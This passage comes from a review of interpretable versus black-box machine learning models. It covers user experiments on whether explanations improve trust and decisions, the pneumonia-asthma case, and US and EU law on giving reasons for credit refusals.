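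To measure understanding, Bell and colleagues recruited 168 people who worked in education and 168 who worked in real estate. Each person tried one black box and one readable model. For each, they predicted the model's output for a student or house, then named its most important feature. On average, people did no better with the readable models, and they found them more confusing. Everyone saw a ranking of the features, but the readable models also came with a formula or a tree diagram, and the extra information may have been too much. Many people who saw a tree named the feature at the top, whether or not it was the most important.

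Bell and colleagues conclude that black boxes may often be both the most accurate models and the easiest to understand. Their evidence is rather thin. Each person did each task only once per model, and some misunderstood the second task. The black box in this part of the study was also a random forest, not the boosted trees. For houses, it was right 78% of the time in the top quarter, the same as the decision tree. The study also tested only what newcomers could learn in about ten minutes. A ranking of features may be quicker to grasp than a formula, but an auditor can't use it to recalculate a decision.

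### Additive models, boosted trees and pretrained networks

The most accurate black-box models for tabular data are usually boosted trees rather than deep networks. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) reports that boosted trees generally outperform deep networks on such data, and *Transformers Boost the Performance of Decision Trees on Tabular Data* (2025) places them at or near the state of the art on many tasks. An exception is TabPFN, a pretrained network that takes in a new table's examples and makes predictions without further training, which has outperformed boosted trees on small datasets.

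The explainable boosting machine is a leading rival among readable models. It is an additive model that learns its curves by boosting and can include terms for pairs of features. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared 16 readable methods on 216 real datasets. For predicting amounts, such as house prices, the best methods were explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression, which searches for a mathematical formula that fits the data. For yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a borrower will repay, no method led consistently. The properties of a dataset were little help in predicting which method would do best, so a bank would have to try several.

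Billa and colleagues compared readable models only with one another, so their results don't show what a bank would lose by giving up boosted trees. They cite an earlier benchmark of additive models, by Kruschel and colleagues, as strong evidence against the supposed trade-off. Rudin and Bell likewise found gaps of about a point or less in overall performance. However, the gap can be larger on a particular dataset or measure, as with the houses. Additive models are likely to fall furthest behind where the outcome depends on combinations of three or more features, because they have no terms for those.

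Readable models may take longer to develop without being less accurate. Billa and colleagues found that methods designed to keep models short took significantly longer to train, and Rudin acknowledges that many organisations have no analysts who know how to build such models.

Pretrained networks might eventually reduce that work. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes one called GAMformer, which takes in a table and produces the curves of an additive model in a single pass. Nobody can follow how the network arrives at the curves, but the bank would score applicants with the curves alone, so an applicant could check her score against them without understanding the network.

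### Images, speech and open-ended language

Readable models work on tables because each column already means something. An image model receives pixels and a speech model receives sound waves, and a short formula can do little with either. Rudin notes that a model that uses only a few pixels is no easier to understand. Words have meanings, but a formula that gave each word a fixed weight could not distinguish "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog". Deep learning succeeded on tasks like these, which had long been very difficult for computers. Berkouk, Arfaoui and Pialat (2025) write in *The explainability of AI in the era of deep learning* that this success made the question of understanding AI systems unavoidable.

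Rudin's best example for images is a network that compares parts of a new photograph with parts of its training photographs. It labels a bird as a clay-colored sparrow because the head, throat and feathers resemble those of sparrows in the training data, and it combines the similarities in a weighted sum. She reports that such networks are about as accurate as the black-box networks they were built from. The comparisons are part of the calculation, unlike a heat map made afterwards. But a deep network still computes how similar two bird heads are, in a way that nobody can interpret.

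Chatbots, the AI that most people now use directly, have no interpretable alternative. Nobody has written a short formula or list of rules that can summarise a contract or answer whatever question a user types, so users must choose between an opaque system and no system.

Institutions use tabular data to make many of the decisions that people most want explained. Bell and colleagues looked at about 80 public-policy projects by Data Science for Social Good and found that at least three quarters used tabular data. Interpretable and black-box models can also work together. A bank could have a language model read an applicant's payslips and then use a scorecard to decide on the application. The applicant couldn't follow how the language model found her income, but she could see the figure and correct it.

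### Whether a well-tested black box needs explaining

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine should prefer accuracy when a black box predicts better than an interpretable model. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still aren't certain why lithium stabilises mood. Patients care more about whether a treatment works than about why. Less accurate models put patients at risk, so London considers a blanket preference for simple models a "lethal prejudice" unless some other benefit makes up for that risk. The jurors who voted on strokes and kidney transplants mostly preferred accuracy too.

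Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, reply that an accurate system helps patients only if doctors use it well. Suppose that doctors alone are right 80% of the time, an interpretable system 90% and a black box 95%. If doctors always follow the interpretable system but follow the black box in a random half of cases, they will be right 90% of the time with the interpretable system and 87.5% with the black box. Hatherley and colleagues cite research in which experts were especially likely to reject algorithms and people rejected algorithms that seemed opaque.

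This reply depends on doctors following readable systems more often. In the bike rental experiment, showing people how the model worked hardly increased its use, and Bell's participants found readable models more confusing. Hatherley and colleagues are more convincing when they distinguish accuracy from benefit to patients. Doctors can trust aspirin because trials have compared patients who took it with patients who didn't. Accuracy on stored records is weaker evidence, as the pneumonia model shows. The comparison with aspirin therefore supports opaque systems that have improved patients' health in trials, which is a stricter test than accuracy.

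Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, argues that trust has never required transparency. He starts from research that divides trust into the beliefs that someone is capable, reliable, ethical and sincere. He argues that a military system could earn the first three if it worked under every test condition and held back whenever it might harm civilians, even if nobody could follow its calculations. People trust each other without seeing into each other's minds. Dog owners often trust their dogs more than an animal psychologist would, because they know them well. Wood therefore wants soldiers and doctors to act as "handlers" of AI systems, who learn from experience when to hold a system back.

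Wood has in mind professionals who work with the same system for a long time. He concedes that even they may need some technical knowledge, as well as familiarity, to predict what a system will do. A loan applicant may encounter the bank's model only once, so she has no chance to become familiar with it.

### A legal duty to use readable models

If a readable model is as accurate as the black box, London's argument gives no reason to prefer the black box. The journalist Nicolas Kayser-Bril proposes that lawmakers require operators of automated systems to use interpretable models, at least in those cases. He argues that the market hasn't done this already because nobody will pay for a short list of conditions they could apply in their head, while a mysterious black box sells. Guillaud (2026) quotes both the proposal and the explanation with approval in *Interprétable plutôt qu’explicable*.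 COMPAS fits this account, since courts kept paying for it when a free list of three rules did about as well.

Rudin suggested much the same rule in 2019 for certain high-stakes decisions, along with a weaker one that would require organisations introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are. The stronger rule needs a definition of equal performance. On Bell's housing data, the best readable model was one point behind by one measure and seven by another, and a company could pick whichever measure favoured its product. A company that sells black boxes also has little reason to search hard for a readable rival. The weaker rule has the same problem, but it would put the company's figures on record, so outside researchers could try to beat them.

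## User experiments: whether explanations help people judge a system

A law requiring readable models would help loan officers and applicants only if they could use what they read. Researchers have tested this by giving some people an explanation with a system's output and others only the output. On average, explanations make people trust a system somewhat more but hardly improve their decisions. In some experiments, people who could see a model's whole formula were worse at correcting its mistakes.

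### Trust, reliance and correct decisions

Trust and reliance can differ, so experiments need to measure both, as well as how often people's final judgments are correct. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) criticizes many studies for measuring trust as a general attitude and never comparing it with the system's performance.

For yes-or-no decisions, simple arithmetic connects reliance with correct decisions:

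correct decisions = p × a + (1 − p) × c

An explanation can improve people's decisions on average by making them agree more often with a good model, even if they get no better at telling when it is wrong. Suppose a bank's model is right about 80% of loan applications, and a loan officer accepts 80% of its right outputs and overrules 40% of its wrong ones. She gets 72% of cases right. The bank then adds an explanation that makes her trust the model more, so she accepts 95% of its right outputs and overrules only 10% of its wrong ones. She now gets 78% of cases right, although she catches only a quarter as many of the model's errors.

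She would still have done better by never overruling the model, which was right 80% of the time. To beat that, she has to catch more errors than the number of right outputs she rejects. If she rejects 5% of the right outputs, she must catch more than 20% of the wrong ones. If the model were right 95% of the time, she would have to catch more than 95% of the wrong ones at the same rejection rate. The more accurate a system is, the harder it is for any explanation to help a person using it do better than the system alone.

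### Apartment prices with the formula visible or hidden

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested readable models in four preregistered experiments. They asked 3,800 people in the US to estimate the prices of New York apartments, most of them with help from a linear model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, such as its floor area, its number of bathrooms and its distance from the subway. Some people saw the model's coefficients, while others saw just a box labelled "model". For some, the model used two features (bathrooms and floor area), and for others it used all eight. The researchers set the coefficients so that both models gave the same rounded price for every test apartment but one, so any difference in behaviour on those apartments had to come from how the model was presented.

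In the first experiment, participants practised on ten apartments and learned what each had sold for. Then, for each of twelve new apartments, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. Another group had no model.

People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at predicting the model's output. Those who saw all eight coefficients were the worst, behind even the groups that saw none, apparently because the longer formula confused them. The average errors of the best and worst groups differed by $129,000, on apartments that sold for about $1.2 million.

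Understanding the model did not lead people to follow it more. On the ten ordinary apartments, people who saw the two-feature formula stayed no closer to the model's predictions than people who had the eight-feature black box. They did say they were more confident in the model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but this small difference did not reappear in the second experiment. Everyone who had a model was more accurate than the group without one, but they would have been more accurate still if they had copied its predictions.

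The last two apartments tested whether people would catch large mistakes. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, which worked well enough for normal apartments. The researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet, which the model priced at $1.5 million. Anyone who saw the coefficients could have worked out that the bathrooms contributed $1.05 million. Yet people who saw the coefficients corrected the price less than people who didn't, and those with the two-feature formula gave an average estimate of $1.48 million. The other apartment was real, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, and the model overpriced it too. People without a model came closest to the true price, and people who saw the coefficients did worse than people with a black box.

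The researchers had expected visible coefficients to help, so they ran three more experiments to find out what had happened.

| Experiment | People | What was new | Effect of visible coefficients on correcting the model's price for the three-bathroom apartment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,250 | | People corrected it less |
| 2 | 750 | Prices a tenth as high, closer to typical US prices | People corrected it less |
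| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before they saw the model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | People did not guess the model's prediction, and half saw a warning about unusual apartments | People corrected it less without the warning, with no significant difference when they saw it |

The second experiment ruled out unfamiliarity with New York prices as the cause. The third measured how far people moved from their own first estimate towards the model's, as Logg and colleagues had done with guesses of weight. Again, people followed the readable model about as much as the black box. They also followed a supposed "human expert" no more closely than a black box.

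In the third experiment, however, visible coefficients no longer made people worse at correcting the model's mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two reasons. Participants had already looked at each apartment on its own, so they may have noticed the odd number of bathrooms before the coefficients could distract them. They also saw their own first estimate as they gave their final answer, whereas participants in the earlier experiments saw their guess of the model's prediction. In those experiments, people who understood the formula guessed a high price and may have stuck to it. People with a black box guessed lower, apparently because they assumed the model would allow for the odd layout.

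The fourth experiment distinguished between these explanations by removing the guess. Without a warning, people who saw the coefficients still corrected the mistakes less. When a line of red text warned that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, people corrected the price more, whether or not they could see the coefficients. Both results fit the idea that the coefficients had distracted people from the apartment itself, although the researchers did not track where people looked.

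The warning helped more than the formula, even though it didn't explain how the model worked. A bank could similarly flag applicants who look unlike its past borrowers, even if its model were a deep network. The bank would need to know in advance what counts as unusual, as the researchers did.

People estimating prices one after another did not use the formula to check the model, even though the fault was visible in it. An auditor with time and a calculator would have found the bathroom problem quickly, so these experiments do not show that formulas are useless. The two-feature model may also have put people off because it ignored six facts they could see. The eight-feature model had a negative coefficient for the total number of rooms, which came from overlap with other features but could easily look like an error.

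### A wolf in the snow

The best-known favourable result comes from the paper that introduced LIME. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately built a bad program to tell wolves from huskies by training it on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The program learned to detect snow. They then showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, of which eight were right. The other two mistook a husky in snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky.

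At first, 10 of the 27 students said they trusted the program to work well in the real world, and 12 mentioned snow or the background as something it might be using. The students then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations, which left only the image patches that had mattered most. After that, 3 students trusted the program and 25 mentioned the snow.

Here an explanation made people trust a bad system less, as DARPA had hoped. But the conditions were favourable. All the students had taken a graduate course in machine learning and knew that programs can pick up accidental patterns. Anyone could also see the fault once the irrelevant parts of the picture were gone. And every student answered the same questions twice, but no comparison group looked at the photographs again without explanations, so some students might have spotted the snow on a second look anyway.

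The program was always bad, so this test cannot show whether explanations would also have turned students against a good one. Another experiment in the same paper provides a little evidence on that, since most people recruited online could use LIME's explanations to pick the better of two programs that sorted texts. But choosing between two programs is easier than deciding whether to accept a single output, as a loan officer must.

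### An explanation for the losing side

In most experiments, participants take the role of the person who receives the system's advice. Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin instead asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. Some read how the AI worked, some read how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest got no explanation. *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a November 2026 press release from ResponseSource, reports that explanations raised people's confidence that the process was reliable from 2.82 to 4.22 on a seven-point scale, and their emotional confidence in it from 2.72 to 3.60.

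This is a large effect, as the average rating went from clear distrust to slightly above the midpoint. It also addresses how people feel about an explanation after a refusal, which the surveys left open.

People given an explanation were also less inclined to appeal. On a seven-point scale, intention to appeal averaged 5.26 without an explanation, 4.46 with an account of how the AI worked and 4.33 with an account of how it had reached its recommendation. Discouraging an appeal avoids pointless effort if the court was right, but deprives someone of a remedy if it was wrong. The reported results cover trust and intentions, but not whether people became better at telling a sound ruling from an unsound one.

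The researchers found that explanations worked mainly by making people feel respected, which accounted for 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and trust. Marius Claudy, one of the researchers, says giving an explanation shows that the court respects people's need to understand the decision. Showing respect is a decent reason to give explanations, but a court could also do it with an account that was plausible and wrong. The same concern applies to Ostinelli and colleagues' finding that merely offering an explanation made people feel they understood an algorithm better.

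Chatbots may make this kind of trust easier to produce. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people charts from explanation methods such as SHAP and LIME, with and without a plain-language account written by the language model GPT-5.6 Sol. The written accounts raised people's sense of understanding by 0.35 points and their trust by 0.26 points on five-point scales. Both gains appeared in all seven scenarios and were largest for people who had seen the fewest such charts.

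A bank that sends customers Shapley values would probably please them by adding a paragraph of this kind. But Truss and colleagues measured how well people felt they understood the charts, not whether they could answer questions about the model or make better decisions. People overestimate their understanding in many areas, so feeling that they understand a chart is weak evidence that they do.

### True facts that hide a discriminatory model

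An explanation can also make people trust a bad system more, the opposite of what happened in the wolf experiment. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, produced such an explanation without using any false statements.

Their model predicted whether law graduates would pass the bar exam, the test that lawyers must pass to practise in the US. It used only race and gender, and predicted that every Black man would fail and everyone else would pass. On the researchers' data about 20,000 candidates from the 1990s, the model was right 93.7% of the time. Predicting that everyone would pass would have been right 94.8% of the time.

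The researchers showed 83 people eight candidates each and asked them to judge who would pass the exam. The first group saw each candidate's profile, the model's prediction and a note about who had developed the model. A second group also saw statistics on the model's accuracy. A third saw all of that, plus charts comparing the candidate with others on every feature in the data, and profiles of three similar candidates. The model ignored grades and test scores, but the charts made it look as if it used them. The profiles gave the similar candidates' real exam results, not the model's predictions, which helped hide that the model predicted every Black man would fail.

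| Outcome | Basic information | With accuracy statistics | With everything |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stated trust (higher means more) | 16.8 | 20.1 | 25.3 |
| Agreed with the model | 69.5% (both groups together) | | 82.6% |
| Followed the model when it was wrong | 75.3% (both groups together) | | 89.3% |
| Rated the model fair with respect to race (1 to 7) | 3.9 | 4.8 | 4.8 |

The group that saw everything trusted the model more, agreed with it more and followed more of its mistakes. In the basic group, 12 of 28 people remarked on a problem with race or gender, and fewer did in the other groups. Nobody fully worked out what the model was doing.

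Each group had fewer than 30 people, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The evidence on fairness is less consistent than the paper's title suggests. Of the four ratings of fairness, bias and ethics, only the one about race differed significantly between groups. The results on trust and agreement are stronger.

A single sentence stating that the model fails Black men and passes everyone else would have exposed its bias. A counterfactual explanation could have done the same by showing that a rejected candidate would have passed if he had been white. The problem was which facts the researchers chose to show, so checking each statement for accuracy would not have revealed it. A regulator who asks a bank for accurate information about its model could therefore receive a great deal of it without learning that the model discriminates.

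### What the meta-analyses find

Individual experiments can disagree, so researchers have pooled them. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.20 between explainability and trust. Explainability therefore accounts statistically for only about 4% of the variation in trust (0.20 squared). Atf and Lewis call the correlation moderate in their abstract, but it is weak by the scale they use.

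The studies also differed a great deal. In one that Atf and Lewis describe, Vienna residents who used a carbon footprint calculator cared little about the detailed account of its calculations. They trusted it mainly because university researchers had built it, not a company. In another, on how people judge claims, explanations of a model's predictions increased trust more for false claims than for true ones. Atf and Lewis found little sign that researchers had left weak results unpublished, but they did not rate the individual studies for risk of bias.

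Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, examined whether people made correct decisions. He pooled 33 studies from 27 articles in which people chose between two answers. One comparison, with 4,589 participants, compared people who had an AI's prediction and an explanation with people who had no help, so it measured the combined effect of the two. The other, with 7,706 participants, isolated the effect of the explanation by comparing people who had both with people who had only the prediction.

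| Comparison | Difference in correct decisions, in standard deviations | Statistically significant? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI and explanation against no help | 0.52 | Yes |
| AI and explanation against AI alone | 0.09 | Yes |
| The same, in studies with a low risk of bias | 0.05 | No |
| The same, in studies with some concerns | 0.11 | Yes |
| The same, in studies with a high risk of bias | 0.28 | Yes |

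Nearly all the benefit came from the AI's prediction. A gain of 0.52 would lift someone from the middle of a group to about the 70th percentile, and a gain of 0.09 to about the 54th.

Even 0.09 is probably too high, since the effect shrinks as study quality rises. Haag rated each study with a standard tool for randomised trials, which covers, for example, how the researchers assigned people to groups and whether they dropped participants afterwards. He was lenient in counting a study as having a low risk of bias if its only fault was the lack of a published plan. Without the four studies at high risk of bias, the estimate falls to 0.07 and is no longer statistically significant. An earlier version of the analysis, *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (Haag, 2024), also arrived at 0.09, from 16 studies, so doubling the evidence has not changed the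 estimate.

The type of explanation made no clear difference. Feature attributions had an effect of 0.11, explanations using similar examples 0.07 and counterfactuals −0.02, and the gaps between them could easily be due to chance. These studies measured whether people classified cases correctly and did not test whether counterfactuals help refused applicants decide what to change.

Haag concludes that the value of an explanation depends heavily on the task and the setting, but his figures only partly support this. Most of the variation between studies came from five unusual results. Without them, the studies agreed fairly well, and the average effect was still only 0.10. Explanations may therefore do little in most of the settings researchers have tried, though this evidence is not conclusive, because removing the most extreme results always makes the rest look more alike.

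An average effect near zero can also hide a change in how people rely on a system. The bank's model is right 80% of the time. If an explanation leads an officer to accept 5 percentage points more of its right outputs and catch 20 points fewer of its wrong ones, her overall accuracy stays the same, but she lets more of the model's errors through. Pooled accuracy figures cannot show how often this happens.

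The two meta-analyses can be compared only loosely, because the studies differ and many of those on trust were not experiments with two equal groups. If they had been, the correlation of 0.20 would correspond to a difference in trust of about 0.4 standard deviations, more than four times the effect on decisions. The comparison still suggests that explanations change what people say about a system more than how well they use it.

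### What seems to decide the outcome

The most obvious difference between the experiments where explanations helped and those where they didn't is whether people could check the explanation against something they already knew. The students knew that snow is not part of a wolf. People who judged bar exam candidates could not check whether the model really used grades, because the screen didn't show it. A loan officer who reads that the model counted two missed payments can look at the file or phone the applicant, but if she reads that a feature contributed −1.2 to the score, she has to trust the bank. None of the experiments above isolated this factor, so it remains a plausible reading of them.

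People may not check a model even when they can. The apartment buyers could have multiplied three bathrooms by $350,000, but they didn't. Asking people for their own judgement first may help. That was the main change in the third apartment experiment, and Ventura and colleagues cite research in which the same requirement reduced over-reliance on AI advice and sometimes improved decisions. However, this step takes time, which is a drawback for a bank that bought a model to save time.

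Expertise also seems to matter, but only expertise in the task. Truss and colleagues describe experiments in which heat maps helped professionals find manufacturing defects and read medical images. These professionals can tell whether a highlighted region is a plausible place for a fault. Truss and colleagues also cite work in which a language model's written reasoning improved diagnoses compared with its standard output. Training in AI protects people from misplaced trust less than one might expect. In one study that Truss and colleagues cite, people with and without an AI background both put unwarranted faith in numerical explanations. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues mention another in which data scientists trusted interpretability tools too much and misused them.

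A wrong explanation can do harm even when the advice is right. According to research that Truss and colleagues cite, people who received correct advice with an incorrect explanation picked up the faulty reasoning and kept using it after they stopped working with the AI.

### Telling people about a model's limits

Another idea is to tell people where a system fails. Ventura and colleagues tested this with 418 people in the UK, who rated an AI's predictions about 15 photographs of skin lesions. Each photograph came with a score for the risk of melanoma, a heat map made with integrated gradients, and a score for how closely the photograph resembled the AI's training data. Before they started, one group received no examples of the AI's predictions. Other groups saw examples of confident predictions, unconfident ones, or both. The last group saw both kinds and also learned that slightly blurring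 or rotating a photograph could drastically change the AI's answer.

The abstract reports that disclosing these limits reliably affected how well people's ratings of single cases matched the AI's performance, but the detailed results are weaker. The researchers compared people's ratings with six measures of that performance. After adjusting for differences between participants, they found that the group that learned about the limits differed significantly from the group without examples on three of the six measures for trust and four for estimated accuracy. The groups did not differ on a general questionnaire about trust after the same adjustment. The comparison that would isolate the effect of disclosure is between the group that learned about the limits and the group that saw both kinds of example, and those two groups did not differ significantly.

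Which 15 photographs a person saw explained about 31% of the variation in how far people's trust was from the AI's performance, compared with about 3% for the information they received beforehand. Ventura and colleagues think participants picked up on the quality of the predictions they saw. But part of the effect may be arithmetic, because some sets of photographs contained more wrong predictions than others. If everyone had rated the AI at 70 out of 100, they would have been close to its actual performance for some sets and far from it for others. The choice of photographs explained only about 6% of the variation in the ratings themselves.

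People also did not get better at matching their trust to the AI's performance over the 15 cases, which is unsurprising because they never learned which predictions were right. A dermatologist who gets biopsy results has a much better chance of learning when to overrule the AI. So does a loan officer who later sees which borrowers repaid, although she never finds out whether the applicants she refused would have repaid.

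Participants' ratings of their trust in a prediction, its trustworthiness and its accuracy correlated at 0.87 or higher, so they barely distinguished between the three. If the public also uses these words almost interchangeably, a survey that asks whether people "trust" an AI may mostly measure how accurate they think it is.

### Short tasks and paid volunteers

Nearly all these participants were volunteers on online platforms who earned a few dollars for a task that had no consequences for them. People in the first apartment experiment received $2.50 each, regardless of how accurate they were. Ventura and colleagues offered a small bonus to those who best estimated the AI's accuracy. They balanced their sample by age, sex and region, but two thirds of the participants had a university degree. A patient looking at a photograph of their own mole would presumably examine the explanation more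 closely, and might also be more anxious to believe it.

The tasks were also short. Ventura's participants spent about 34 minutes on the whole study, and Correll's saw eight candidates. A loan officer may use the same model for years, and could learn from its explanations what kinds of mistakes it makes. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that research on people working with AI should study this learning directly. Haag had to leave out experiments that showed explanations only after a task, to prepare people for the next one, so his estimate of 0.09 does not cover that use.

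People affected by a decision are even harder to study. The Dublin participants only imagined losing a case, while real litigants have more at stake and often have a lawyer to advise them. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* reviewed the evidence in July 2026 and found no study of how AI had affected people in the UK whose own legal matters it had helped to sort, advise on or decide. The evaluations it did find drew on the views of the people who operate the systems.

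## Cases and law: what explanations people receive in practice

Outside experiments, what patients, borrowers and benefit claimants learn about a decision depends on the law where they live and on whether anyone in the organisation can interpret the model. In the field's best-known case of an interpretable model preventing a mistake, researchers and doctors interpreted the model, and the models they rejected were never used on patients.

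### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a large research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. The most accurate models were neural networks. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports accuracy as the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random one who survived. On one set of patients, a neural network scored 0.86 and logistic regression scored 0.77.

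The team was also training a rule-based model, which was less accurate but easy to read. It learned a rule that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia, as Caruana recalls in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*. The doctors on the project said the pattern was probably real. Hospitals considered asthma so serious a risk that they usually admitted these patients at once, often straight to intensive care, and fewer of them died because the treatment worked. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have sent home patients who badly needed that treatment.

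Testing a network's accuracy could not have exposed this problem. The test patients came from the same records, so those with asthma had received the same intensive care. Rating them as low risk was therefore correct and improved the network's score. Nobody could have found the pattern by reading the network's weights either.

Someone who already suspected a problem with asthma could have changed that entry in a patient's record and watched the network's output. Caruana and colleagues write that the team knew several ways to repair the networks but worried about what else the networks might have learned. For example, if doctors also treat pregnant women with pneumonia more aggressively, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. The team therefore used logistic regression, which had also learned the asthma pattern, but as a negative weight that anyone could see and change.

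In 2015, Caruana and colleagues returned to the data and fitted an additive model to 14,199 patients, with a term for each of 46 features and for ten pairs of features. The model again gave patients with asthma a lower risk. It also gave a lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, who the researchers suspect had also received earlier or more aggressive care. The model scored 0.858, compared with 0.849 for boosted trees and 0.843 for logistic regression, so being readable did not reduce its accuracy here. An analyst could correct the model by deleting the asthma term. Retraining without the asthma feature would be less reliable, because the records also list wheezing and chronic lung disease, which could take over part of its effect.

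One case proves that a model can do well on test data and still be dangerous to use, but it is weak evidence of how often that happens or how often a reader would notice. Doctors could easily spot the asthma rule because it contradicted what they knew, whereas people estimating apartment prices overlooked a fault that was just as visible. Nobody demonstrated that the networks had learned the rule. Caruana and colleagues infer it from the simpler model, which is reasonable because finding the pattern would have made a network more accurate.

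### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders have had to give refused applicants reasons since the 1970s. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require lenders to state the principal reasons and to be specific. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Calls for Increased Specificity and Accuracy on Reasons for Credit Denials* (2023) quotes a further requirement that the reasons "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The law therefore requires explanations to be faithful, since a plausible reason that played no part in the score would break the rule.

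The rule requires little else. According to the official commentary on Regulation B, a lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and more than four reasons are unlikely to help her. The regulation's sample letter lists 23 reasons and one open-ended option, as National Law Review's *CFPB Issues Guidance on Credit Denials by Lenders Using Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes. Using that letter, the bank could tell the woman it refused that she had missed payments and had too much debt for her income. It would not have to tell her how many points she lost for either problem or what would have got her the loan.

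With a score card, the bank finds the reasons by comparing her points on each feature with those of a reference group and listing the largest shortfalls. Among other methods, the commentary allows the bank to use either all applicants or those who scored at or just above the pass mark as the reference group. On the score card version of the bank's formula, she is 12 points behind the average applicant on missed payments, 8 on debt and 3 on income, so the letter would list missed payments first. If applicants who only just pass earn $40,000 on average, have a debt share of 0.25 and have missed 1.5 payments, she is 10 points behind them on debt, 4 on missed payments and 3 on income, so the letter would list debt first. Both letters would be lawful and faithful. With three features, the choice of group affects only the order of the reasons, but with 30 it could affect which reasons she is given.

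A deep network has no points to subtract, so the bank has to estimate them. It can proceed as follows:

1. Calculate a Shapley value for each feature, compared with a reference group.
2. Add together the values of features that describe the same thing, such as two records of missed payments.
3. Match each group of features to a phrase that an applicant will understand.
4. Print the phrases for the groups that lowered her score most.

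The first step can go wrong because different attribution methods often rank features differently. Even when the Shapley values are sound, the third step can introduce an error. If the network lowered her score because of where she shops, and the bank ticks "insufficient income" as the closest phrase on the form, the reason in her letter is false.

In 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, told lenders that they could not excuse a missing or inaccurate reason by saying their technology was "too complicated or opaque to understand", as ABA Banking Journal (2022) reported. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), it added that lenders could not rely on the sample reasons when these did not accurately or specifically identify the real ones.

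The bureau withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, and they remain on its list of *Withdrawn Guidance*. In its Federal Register notice (2025), the bureau gave general reasons for withdrawing a large batch of documents, such as a policy of issuing only guidance that reduces the burden on companies. It did not single out either circular as misreading the law. It also announced that it would reduce its enforcement to what statutes require.

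The duty to give accurate reasons still applies because it did not come from the circulars. Lawyers at the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) point out that companies that ignore it still risk private lawsuits. The CFPB amended Regulation B in 2026, but the changes listed in Goodwin's *CFPB Finalizes Rule To Scale Back ECOA Protections* (2026) concern disparate impact (rules that look neutral but hurt one group more), special credit programmes and deadlines for small-business lending. A lender that uses a deep network therefore has the same legal duty as before, but is probably less likely to face a federal investigation for ignoring it.

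Another regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), supervises national banks. On November 4, 2026, it issued a framework for examining how they use AI, *Super Intelligence* (2026), named after the government's new term for the technology. The framework covers credit decisions but sets no new expectations for banks, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, says the framework ignores the risk of AI models rejecting creditworthy people without a clear reason. The group wants independent audits of lending models and a guaranteed explanation for every refusal made with AI, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026). Lenders must already give applicants reasons, so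 the audits would add more than the guarantee. An auditor who can run the model could test whether the stated reasons match what it does.

From January 1, 2027, banks in Colorado must disclose their use of AI, show customers all the data the AI used to refuse them a loan or account, and let them correct mistakes, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). The state's rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection (PYMNTS, *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*, 2026). A customer who sees this data could discover that her file contains somebody else's missed payment, even if nobody could explain how the network had weighed it.

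### European rights to an explanation

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Where a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still ask for a human to intervene, give their view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The regulation mentions a right to an "explanation" only in recital 71, which is part of the preamble, so it was open to doubt whether people had that right.

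The word "solely" could also have left a large loophole, because a credit agency calculates the score but a lender makes the decision. The EU's Court of Justice closed much of that loophole in the 2023 SCHUFA case. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that the score itself counts as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), the Court ruled on what the information must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. The agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". It also sent her a score suggesting that her credit was very good.

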